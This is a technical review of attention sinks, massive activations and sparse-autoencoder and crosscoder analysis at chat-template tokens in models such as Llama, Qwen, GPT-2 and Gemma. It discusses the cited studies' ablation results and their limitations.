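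A special token can develop massive activations away from position 0, at least in Llama 3.2 3B. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* moved the begin-of-text token to the sixteenth position, where it had massive activations and was a sink from layer 1 on. A researcher could test whether an end-of-turn token does the same by measuring how much it attends to itself in the layers before the step-up block.

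### What attention heads read at a spike token

Before an attention head reads a spike token, RMSNorm rescales its vector. Take $d=4{,}096$ and a token A with 2,000 and 1,000 in its two spike channels and values near 1 or −1 everywhere else. The denominator, ignoring $\varepsilon$ and the gains, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2000^2+1000^2+4094}{4096}}\approx 35$$

Token B has smaller massive activations in the same ratio, 800 and 400, so its denominator is about 14:

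| Channel | Token A before | Token A after | Token B before | Token B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First spike channel | 2,000 | 57 | 800 | 57 |
| Second spike channel | 1,000 | 29 | 400 | 29 |
| Each other channel | About 1 | 0.03 | About 1 | 0.07 |

The two vectors are almost identical after normalisation. Even if all 4,094 small channels had opposite signs in A and B, the cosine similarity would be 0.995.

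The keys are then nearly constant too. In Llama and Qwen models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens usually span only one or two dimensions. A head becomes a sink head if the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other tokens. Li, Jiang and colleagues saw this in the third layer of Llama 2 7B. In heads where the main direction of the query matrix matched the first token's key, nearly every token had a positive score with that key.

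The learned gains weaken this effect. Li, Jiang and colleagues measured the first token of Llama 2 7B after normalisation and found a value of 1.26 in channel 2533 and an average magnitude of 0.0048 across channels. The gain on channel 2533 must be small, since the example gives a value in the tens. The ordinary channels then have a combined length of at least about 0.3, which is roughly a quarter of the large value, compared with about 3% in token A. A head may therefore be able to read more from spike tokens than their near-perfect similarity in the residual stream suggests.

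The small components also remain in the residual stream. After the step-up block, the token's query is almost constant too, so the information it has gathered has little effect on which tokens it attends to next. Attention heads can still add values to it that differ from text to text. Once the step-down block cancels the massive activations, the final layers can use these small components at their normal scale. An end-of-turn token with massive activations would carry information poorly through the middle layers, but it would still carry some.

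The same arithmetic affects steering. Peng and colleagues show that a small change $\delta$ at right angles to a vector $x$ changes the normalised vector by about $\delta/r$, where $r$ is the RMSNorm denominator. They use this to explain why a large vector keeps its direction during training, but it also applies to an experimenter's edit. At token A, an edit has about 1/35 of the effect it would have at an ordinary token with $r=1$. An edit at a spike token may therefore do nothing because it is too small, even if its direction is meaningful.

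### A different circuit in GPT-2

Unlike Llama, GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding and a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced GPT-2's first-token sink to the query bias, the first MLP and the key weights. They tested the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, split equally among natural language, mathematics and code.

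The score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ contains the term

$$\Delta_j=b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

which doesn't depend on $i$. A large $\Delta_j$ therefore attracts attention to position $j$ from every later token. At the first position, the first MLP converts the position vector into very large values in channels 138, 378 and 447. The key weights turn these values towards the query bias, which makes $\Delta$ exceptionally large there.

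Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part of the model at a time. They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first position in layers 4 to 11. It was 0.563 in the unmodified model:

| Change | Attention remaining |
|---|---|
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 3.0% |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of the first two tokens | 6.2% |
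| Remove all position vectors | 17.5% |
| Remove the query bias | 44.7% |
| Skip every MLP | 50.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three large channels | 65.2% |
| Swap the raw position directions in the first MLP's output | 99.0% |
| Zero the first token's embedding | 99.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 100.0% |

The embedding result rules out token identity as the cause, and the random-channel control shows that the three large channels have a specific role. Skipping every MLP is weaker evidence because it disrupts the whole model. The identified circuit is incomplete, since removing the query bias leaves nearly half of the attention.

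In GPT-2, the input already encodes which token comes first. In Llama, that information comes from the attention mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. In both models, an early MLP then produces large values in fixed channels, and the key weights convert these into high attention scores. Removing the query bias more than halves the sink in GPT-2, but Llama has no query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also occur in models without query biases, without position vectors or without MLPs, so no single part of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary in every architecture.

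## Training experiments that remove sinks or large activations

In a trained model, massive activations and attention sinks usually occur at the same tokens, so it is hard to tell whether one depends on the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues separated them by training models from scratch and changing one design choice at a time. Their baseline is a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer. The paper gives the training budget as 100 billion tokens, but its listed settings of 5,000 steps with 2 million tokens each add up to 10 billion.

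For each model they report perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio. The sink ratio is the broader sink score described earlier, the share of heads in which at least one position in the first half of a 64-token text scores above 0.3. A position's score is the total attention it receives divided by 64, even though fewer tokens can attend to later positions. The first token therefore needs an average of 30% of the attention from all 64 tokens, while a token at position 31 needs 58% from the 33 tokens that can attend to it, so the ratio mostly detects sinks near the start.

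The baseline has a sink ratio of 46.0%, about half the score of the released LLaMA2-7B on the similar measure described earlier. Doubling the training budget raised the ratio to 63.3% and lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848, so these models are still early in training. The tables give one value per setting with no error estimates, so differences of a few points may be noise.

### Sinks without massive activations

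| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalisation for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| 32 heads of dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 512 heads of dimension 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |

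Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block. In a vector with 4,096 channels, RMSNorm limits every channel to $\sqrt{4096}=64$ before the learned gains, so a single MLP can no longer add thousands to the residual stream. The largest activation fell by 86%, but the sink ratio hardly changed.

DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a bounded function that acts on each channel separately, so one huge value no longer shrinks the other channels, and the model cannot use it to produce a nearly constant vector. The model trained with DynamicTanh still had the highest sink ratio in the table. Its heads used the first token as their sink by some other means, which the paper does not identify. Sun, Canziani and colleagues say that DynamicTanh prevents massive activations entirely, but the model's largest activation was 153, which is above the threshold of 100 from the earlier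 definition, though 25 times smaller than the baseline's.

The amplifier described in the previous section is therefore only one of the ways a model can learn to build a sink. Experiments that changed the MLP also support this. With an ungated GeLU MLP, the sink ratio was 69.3% and the largest activation was 3,369. With a single linear layer in place of each MLP, they were 58.9% and 688, and with extra attention layers in place of the MLPs, they were 73.9% and 637. The last two designs build up large values gradually over several layers.

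Reducing the head dimension has the opposite effect and removes most sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a small head has too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from all the other keys. Going from 128 dimensions to 8 with the same number of heads also cuts the total width of attention from 4,096 to 256, which could damage the model in other ways. The run with 512 heads restored the full width but still had a sink ratio of only 11.0%. Its largest activation was 1,205, so massive activations can also persist when few heads have a sink. Another possible reason for the loss of sinks is that heads this small can't easily concentrate their attention on any token.

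The size of the activations also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, the largest activation rose to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. In small three-layer models, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* found that replacing the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent removed the large activations but left the sinks in place. The paper's tentative explanation is that as the sink forms, the gradient on the first token's vector shrinks but keeps its direction, and Adam rescales it into steps of constant size. The vector therefore keeps growing long after the growth has stopped being useful.

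Sun, Canziani and colleagues' training runs only partly support their suggestion that a high sink ratio is a sign of healthy training. Keeping the learning rate constant after warm-up raised the ratio to 56.8% but worsened perplexity to 10.7. The model with linear layers also had more sinks than the baseline, despite a perplexity of 12.5.

### Heads with nothing to do

The most common explanation for attention sinks is that they let a head contribute almost nothing to the model's output. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* studies this with an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence opens with a start token and continues with characters from a vocabulary of 64. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character copies the one before the trigger. After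 "he", for example, the next character is "h", because "e" is a trigger.

In a transformer with one layer and one head, the MLP learned to predict ordinary characters and the head learned to copy. With the head switched off, copying became worse than random guessing, but ordinary predictions did not change. The head attended to the preceding character at a trigger and to the start token everywhere else. The start token had the shortest value vector.

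A simplified version of the model shows why training leads there. At an ordinary character $v$, the scores for the next character are

$$\log p_v+\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta+\sum_k\frac{M_k\,\xi_k}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,e_k$$

The first term comes from the MLP and is already correct. The other two come from the head. $\alpha$ is the head's attention score for the start token, and $\beta$ is that token's value vector. $M$ is the number of characters so far, $M_k$ is how often character $k$ has occurred, $\xi_k$ is the strength of its value vector, and $e_k$ has a 1 in the entry for that character and 0 elsewhere. The last term is noise because it favours characters merely for having appeared before. With 20 characters so far, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 6 reduces their total share of the attention from 95% to less than 5%.

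Raising $\alpha$ therefore improves the prediction, as long as $\beta$ does no harm. $\beta$ is harmless if all its entries are equal, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each change encourages the other. A harmless value vector lets the model attend to the start token without hurting the prediction, and heavy attention to that token increases the damage from any harmful part of its value vector. The benefit of further increasing $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\alpha}$, so $\alpha$ grows as $\tfrac12\log t$ with training time $t$, even after the task is solved. In the one-layer model, both kinds of error were close to their minimum after about 1,000 steps, but the sink continued to strengthen.

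The same analysis allows solutions with no sink, in which $\beta$ exactly cancels the noise. These solutions depend on the simplifying assumption that the counts $M_k$ are the same everywhere. In real text the counts vary, so the noise differs from one text to the next and a fixed vector cannot cancel it.

Trained language models contain heads that behave like the one in the toy task. In Llama 2 7B, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* found a middle-layer head that attends to various tokens in computer code and to the first token in Wikipedia text. Switching it off clearly worsened predictions on code but barely affected them on Wikipedia. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that fires when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. In the paper's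 example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the beginning-of-sequence token had the shortest.

### A task that softmax attention cannot solve without a sink

These examples leave open whether a model could get the same result without a sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that for one task it cannot. A sequence has a start token at position 0, a trigger token at a random position $j$, and random content at every position except the first. The required output at position $i$ is

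$$y_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{j}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{j}x_k & i=j\\[2mm] 0 & i\neq j\end{cases}$$

so the head has to average everything after the start token when it reaches the trigger and write nothing at any other position.

Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to some content token at an ordinary position, where its output must be zero to within 0.01. Unless other contributions cancel it, that token's value vector can be no longer than about 0.05. But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where its output must include the token's content at full strength, so the value vector can't be that small. The head must instead move its attention at ordinary positions to a token with no content, which in this task is the start token.

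For a single layer and any margins $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the theorem guarantees an error level below which every model gives the start token at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention at all ordinary positions, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For several layers, the guarantee is only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more ordinary positions. If the softmax is replaced with ReLU attention, whose weights do not have to sum to one, a single layer solves the task perfectly with no attention on the start token. Similarly, the toy models in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* learned Bigram-Backcopy within 200 steps and formed no sink when trained with ReLU attention.

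Ran-Milo's proof identifies the cause of sinks in this task, since the two kinds of attention differ only in whether the weights must sum to one. The proof covers stacks of single-head attention layers without MLPs. In a full language model, a later MLP might remove unwanted output from a head, so the proof doesn't show that every sink in Llama is unavoidable.

### Gated attention as a test

A head with an explicit off switch should not need a sink. Gated attention provides one by multiplying the head's output by a learned gate. For a gate that acts on a whole head, the usual form is

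$$o_i'=\sigma(w\cdot\tilde x_i)\,o_i, \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the normalised vector at the current position and $w$ is a learned vector. If the gate is close to 0, the head writes almost nothing wherever its attention goes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained eight versions, which differ in what each gate controls and what it depends on:

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
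|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Each channel, depends on the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Each head, depends on the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| All heads together, depends on the current vector | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Each channel, fixed | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Each head, fixed | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| All heads together, fixed | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
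| Depends only on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Depends only on the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

The idle-head explanation accounts for most of this pattern. A fixed gate can't open for a trigger and close afterwards, so the heads still need a sink. A gate shared by all heads can't turn off one head while leaving others on, and it removes only about a third of the sinks. A gate based on the token's embedding can detect an apostrophe but not the context around it, and it removes about as many. Only gates computed from the current vector, separately for each head or channel, remove nearly all sinks, and they don't increase perplexity.

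Two of these runs also differ in their massive activations but hardly in their sinks. The sink ratio is 31.2% with the shared gate and 31.1% with the embedding gate, but the largest activation is six times as large with the embedding gate.

Another way to let a head do nothing is to change the softmax. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list several proposals, among them sigmoid attention and "softmax-off-by-one", which adds 1 to the denominator:

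$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1+\sum_{l\le i}\exp(s_{il})}$$

If ten tokens each have a score $s$ of −5, ordinary softmax still gives them a combined 100% of the attention, whereas the version with an extra 1 in the denominator gives them 6%. The extra 1 acts as a sink that occupies no position and has no value vector. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* cites Gu and colleagues' finding that sigmoid attention prevents sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

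Ran-Milo cites other studies that found no sinks in gated-attention models or in models based on Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text from token to token. However, changing part of the architecture may not be enough to remove sinks. As described earlier, sink tokens persist in models that replace much of their softmax attention with linear attention, and sink-like states appear and disappear across the layers of Qwen3.6-27B. In their GPT-2 study, Ran-Milo and colleagues also warn that a method for removing sinks may work only in the architecture it was designed for, because different models produce sinks through different circuits.

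In a gated model, normalisation would be less likely to erase the content of an end-of-turn token, because the largest channels dominate the vector less strongly. A finding about turn markers in Llama 3 may therefore not apply to a gated model.

### Limiting how much tokens mix

Barbero and colleagues accept that sinks let heads do nothing, and they propose a reason why this would be useful in so many heads. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens. After many layers or over a long text, the vectors at different positions can become too similar to be useful. They measure mixing by how strongly a small change to token $i$ at the input affects token $j$ at the output. They bound this effect by a sum over all the paths the change can take through the layers, where each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it.

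A path through three layers with an attention weight of 0.3 at each step contributes 0.3³ = 0.027. If a sink takes 80% of the attention in every layer and the other tokens share the rest in the same proportions as before, each weight drops to 0.06 and the contribution drops to about 0.0002. The sink's value vector is short, so the attention it receives adds little to any other token.

To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further without the beginning-of-sequence token than with it. But removing that token can disrupt a model in other ways. In models the same researchers trained with a start token always first, leaving it out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). If Gemma was trained in a similar way, part of the extra spread could come from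 the model no longer working properly.

The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, which have more layers and heads through which information can mix. Barbero and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1, where they counted heads that give the beginning-of-sequence token more than 80% of their attention on average:

| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Share of heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
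| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

The idle-head explanation fits these figures equally well. A model with 16,128 heads can include very specialised ones, and more specialised heads are idle more often. The gating experiments don't distinguish between the two accounts either, because a closed gate both stops a head from mixing tokens and allows it to be idle.

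### Nearby text and the length of training contexts

Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose a further function. They observed that sink heads mostly attend to tokens near the current one, and they argue that the first token gives such heads a cheap way to reduce the influence of distant text. To test this, they computed the training loss only at positions within a chosen range:

| Positions included in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
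|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Without the early positions, the sink ratio fell sharply while the largest activation rose, in one case to 11 times the baseline. This appears to be the study's clearest separation of sinks from large activations. The paper concludes that sinks are fundamentally a product of training on short contexts.

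However, the sink ratio was measured on texts of 64 tokens, and the last four models were not directly trained to predict the next token at such early positions. They could have strong sinks for tokens after position 1,024, which a 64-token text would not reveal. Such sinks might also explain why these models still have massive activations. Measuring the ratio on texts of several thousand tokens, only at positions included in the loss, would show whether they do. Until then, the normalisation runs are better evidence that sinks and massive activations can occur separately, because those models were trained on short contexts as well as long ones.

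The argument also has a gap. A model trained only on later positions always has a lot of distant text in its context, so if sinks exist to keep heads from attending to that text, they should be most useful in this model.

The mixing theory predicts more sinks with longer training contexts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the context length. Sinks were almost absent at a length of 128 and became more common as the length increased, until the trend levelled off. The validation losses were comparable. In the 7B models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the sink ratio barely changed between lengths of 256 and 4,096. The two results could both be right if the trend levels off at shorter lengths in larger models. Gu and colleagues found that their sink score tends to fall as the test texts get longer, so the exact percentages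 are hard to compare across studies.

### Whether the start token has to be special

If the purpose of a sink is to rest a head or limit mixing, any token that every later position can reach should do. Barbero and colleagues tested this by varying how a start token appeared in training. They trained 120-million-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, then measured first-token sinks and validation loss with and without the start token. In some runs a token could attend to earlier documents in the same training sequence, and in others only to its own document:

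| Start token in training | Attention across documents | Start token in test | Sink score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only end-of-document markers | Yes | No | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Always first in the sequence | Yes | Yes | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Always first in the sequence | Yes | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| None, only end-of-document markers | No | No | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Before each document | No | Yes | 83.33% | 2.67 |
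| Before each document | No | No | 50.24% | 2.68 |

Models trained without a start token used whatever token came first as the sink and predicted text just as well. The same behaviour appears at a larger scale in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that has no start token. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reports that its first token is always a sink. A model trained with the same start token always in first place lost both its sinks and its ability to predict text when that token was missing.

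This could explain why released models differ. Mistral-7B lost almost all its first-token sinks without its beginning-of-sequence token, which fits the third row if that token always came first in its training data. Llama 3.1 8B kept its sinks from the third layer on, much like a model that had learned to use any first token. A large rise in loss after deleting a start token is therefore weak evidence that the token held information, because the model may just have learned to build its sinks from that one token.

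## What sparse dictionaries find at special tokens

A sparse autoencoder can help show whether the activations at an end-of-turn token encode anything about the user's message. Some latents only indicate which token is present. For example, a single-token latent for the turn-opening token fires about equally strongly on that token in every conversation. A summary latent depends on the preceding text, so its strength at an end-of-turn token changes with what the user wrote. Only a summary latent can pass the prediction test described earlier.

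### Why the first token disrupts SAE training

An SAE's loss is a squared error, so massive activations count far more than ordinary ones. For an SAE that outputs only zeros, the activation of 2,622 from the earlier LLaMA2-7B example would add about 6.9 million to the squared error. At an ordinary token with all 4,096 channels near the median of 0.2, the error would be about 164. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the token with the massive activation would account for about 95% of the total error.

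The SAE can reproduce most of a nearly constant vector with a single latent, but the remaining error can still be large. A 1% error in the value of 2,622 adds 687 to the squared error, four times as much as failing to reconstruct the ordinary vector at all.

A developer can avoid this problem by leaving the beginning-of-sequence token out of training. This loses little, because that token's vector is the same in every text. Padding tokens, which only fill short texts up to a common length, are also natural to exclude. But an SAE trained this way was never trained to reconstruct the excluded tokens, so any latents that fire on them are unreliable.

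Excluding the massive activations at position 0 needs more care in Qwen2.5 because they are on a turn-opening token. A filter for beginning-of-sequence tokens would leave them in, and a filter for turn-opening tokens would also discard the marker of every later turn. Filtering by position avoids both problems.

### Training on whole conversations

The format of the training text also matters. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are public collections of SAEs for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. Li and colleagues report that such projects tend to use the same format as pretraining, in which developers join unrelated documents and cut the result into fixed-length blocks.

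Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST) instead wraps each conversation in the model's chat template and runs it through the model separately. It stores the resulting vectors in a buffer, shuffles them, trains the SAE on half, and refills the buffer from new conversations. The SAE therefore sees the vectors out of order, but the language model computed each one in the context of its original conversation.

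For the ReLU SAE described earlier, on layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, FAST's error at special tokens was 23 times smaller than with ordinary documents. With ordinary documents, the error at special tokens was nine times the average over all tokens. With FAST, it was 0.6 times the average. The size of the benefit varies between models:

| Model and layer | Reduction from switching to chat data | Further reduction from separating conversations |
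|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 12 | 2.1 times | 3.9 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 14 | 1.5 times | 18.5 times |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 18 | 3.6 times | 4.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 | 12.9 times | 1.8 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 9 | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 12 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |

Li and colleagues attribute the second improvement to attention. Tokens in a block can attend to unrelated text before their own conversation, which changes their vectors and adds noise to the gradients that train the SAE. But this should happen in both model families, so it doesn't explain why separating conversations helps Qwen more than Llama.

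Massive activations at position 0 might explain the difference. A block usually starts in the middle of a conversation, so the training data for a block-trained SAE rarely includes a turn-opening token with massive activations. With FAST, the training data includes one at the start of every Qwen conversation. In Llama, position 0 normally holds the begin-of-text token, which is not on the researchers' list of special tokens, so large errors there would not affect the comparison. This explanation is an inference from the published errors, which are not broken down by position.

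Li and colleagues tested their own explanation by putting 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation. They measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient $g$:

$$\mathrm{GSNR}=\frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, the prefix reduced this ratio from 0.50 to 0.22 at training step 10 and from 0.33 to 0.19 at step 80, but had almost no effect at step 50. However, the prefix also moves the first turn-opening token from position 0 to position 512, where it would usually lack massive activations. Testing a prefix of one ordinary token would help show whether the unrelated text or the change in position lowers the ratio, since it would shift the position while adding almost no text.

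A smaller error also doesn't guarantee that the SAE preserves what the model uses. Li and colleagues replaced the model's vectors with SAE reconstructions and measured the KL divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. These are the results at special tokens for the JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training text | Squared error per channel | KL divergence |
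|---|---|---|
| Ordinary documents | 0.58 | 0.00034 |
| Chat data in blocks | 0.083 | 0.00003 |
| Separate conversations (FAST) | 0.0023 | 0.00150 |

FAST had the smallest reconstruction error but the largest divergence, about 50 times that of chat data in blocks. All three divergences are small, and FAST had the lowest divergence in the other six models. Still, the result shows that reconstruction error can be misleading at special tokens. Squared error mostly measures accuracy in the largest channels, but later layers may depend on smaller ones.

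### The dominant latent at the turn-opening token

Li and colleagues looked for latents associated with template tokens by taking each latent's highest activation on a given token within a conversation and averaging it over 1,000 conversations. In the JumpReLU FAST SAE for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, latent 13794 averaged 39.9 on the turn-opening token, and the next-highest latent averaged 5.4. Latent 13794 is the one they later used for steering.

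The latent could be a single-token latent that marks the start of a turn, or one for the massive activations at position 0, which in a Qwen2.5 chat fall on the same token. The averages can't distinguish them because they use only the highest strength in each conversation. If a conversation has five turn-opening tokens, a latent that fires at 39.9 on all of them gets the same score as one that fires at 39.9 on only the first.

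The SAEs trained on ordinary documents give better evidence:

| Model | Training text | Strongest latent on turn-opening token | Next latent | Strongest latent's value on "user" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Ordinary documents | 43.2 | 0.8 | Not in top five |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | FAST | 34.7 | 0.7 | Not in top five |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary documents | 288.5 | 1.9 | 312.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | FAST | 425.7 | 1.8 | 462.5 |
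| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary documents | 132.5 | 2.0 | Not in top five |
| Qwen2.5-3B | FAST | 248.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary documents | 9.2 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FAST | 39.9 | 5.4 | 37.2 |

Ordinary documents contain few if any chat markers, so an SAE trained on them had almost no chance to learn a latent for the start of a turn. But its training data included about 20,000 blocks, each with a token at position 0. The simplest explanation for a strength of 132.5 or 288.5 is that the SAE learned a latent for massive activations, which fired on the turn-opening token because that token came first.

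The values for "user" fit this explanation. All four models use the same template, but the latent fires very strongly on "user" in the 1.5B model and hardly at all in the 3B model. A latent that marked the start of a turn should behave similarly in both. But massive activations fall on different tokens in different models, as earlier measurements showed.

The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues list decoder normalisation among their settings, so each latent's direction probably has length 1. If so, latent 13794 adds a vector of length 40, which is too short to reproduce any activation above the threshold of 100. The corresponding latent in the SAE trained on ordinary documents is even weaker.

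It is also unclear why latent 13794 fires at 37.2 on "user". If the conversations included Qwen's default system message, the word came well after position 0. Without a system message, it came at position 1 and might share the first token's massive activations, like the early template tokens that Wong and colleagues found in a DeepSeek model. The latent averages only 3.7 on "assistant", which also follows a turn-opening token, so it is not a general marker of role names.

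The Llama results are a further reason for caution. In the FAST SAE for Llama-3.2-3B, one latent has an average activation of 37.5 on the header-opening token, and the next highest averages only 0.6. For Llama-3.1-8B, the values are 4.4 and 0.7. This token normally comes after the begin-of-text token, so position 0 can't be the only cause unless the researchers left out the begin-of-text token. SAEs trained on ordinary documents also have a dominant latent on the header-opening token. An SAE may also respond strongly to a token simply because it is unlike anything in the training text.

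Massive activations are therefore the more likely explanation for the dominant latents in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3B, but the question is still open for 7B. A researcher could answer it by comparing the latent's strength at the first turn-opening token with its strength at later ones in the same conversation.

Li and colleagues think activations above 10 are often a sign of numerical instability rather than of a precise meaning. In FAST's SAE for Qwen2.5-7B, only 282 of 28,672 latents exceeded that level in a sample of 10,000. Latent 13794, with an average activation of 39.9, would fall in this group.

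No single latent dominates at the turn-closing token of Qwen2.5-7B, where the five highest average activations range from 2.7 to 4.5. The strongest, latent 20022, also averages between 4.5 and 5.7 on the turn-opening token, "user" and "assistant", so it may mark tokens that belong to the chat template.

Ranking latents by their average activation would make summary latents hard to find even if they were common, because it favours latents that fire in every conversation, and those mostly identify the token. Suppose a latent fires at 50 on the turn-closing token after every question about France, and such questions make up 1% of conversations. It would average 0.5 and miss the top five. Ranking latents by how much their activations vary between conversations would be a better way to look for summaries.

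The same bias could affect interpretability scores. GPT-4o gave a score of 4 or 5 to 21.1% of FAST's latents for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 7.0% of latents from SAEs trained on ordinary documents and 10.2% from SAEs trained on chat data in blocks. Single-token latents can get the top score, so FAST's higher percentage doesn't by itself show that its SAE found more information about conversations.

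### Latents that appear in the chat model only

A different way to find features of template tokens is to look for what chat training adds to a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They ran the same web pages and conversations through both models. For each token, the crosscoder reads a vector $x^{\text{base}}$ from the base model and a vector $x^{\text{chat}}$ from the chat model, then computes one shared set of strengths:

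$$z_k=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_k^{\text{base}}\cdot x^{\text{base}}+e_k^{\text{chat}}\cdot x^{\text{chat}}+b_k\big)$$

It rebuilds each vector with a separate set of directions:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}}=b^{\text{base}}+\sum_k z_k d_k^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}=b^{\text{chat}}+\sum_k z_k d_k^{\text{chat}}$$

If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's vector, its direction for the base model should shrink towards zero. The researchers measure this by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

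$$\Delta_k=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_k^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_k^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_k^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_k^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

The value is 0.5 when the two lengths are equal, and 0.975 when the length is 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if its value is at least 0.9.

A crosscoder latent can look exclusive to the chat model even though both models have the feature. This can happen with the usual sparsity penalty, which is $z_k(\|d_k^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_k^{\text{chat}}\|)$ for each latent. If the feature is weak in the base model, training can remove the latent's base direction because doing so reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error.

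The penalty can also lead the crosscoder to split a shared feature into two latents, one for each model. Suppose a feature has directions of length 1 in both models and a strength of 5. One shared latent adds 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 to the penalty, and two separate latents add 5 + 5 = 10. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, even though splitting the feature creates a chat-only latent for something both models represent. In the crosscoder with this penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

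The proposed solution is BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of active latents across a batch of tokens, 100 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. Large directions no longer add to the loss, and the two separate latents take up two of the active places instead of the one that the shared latent needs.

To check the labels, the researchers measured how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the base model's vectors whenever the latent fires. They looked for the number $\beta$ that minimises

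$$\sum_i\big\|\beta\, z_k(i)\,d_k^{\text{chat}}-x^{\text{base}}(i)\big\|^2$$

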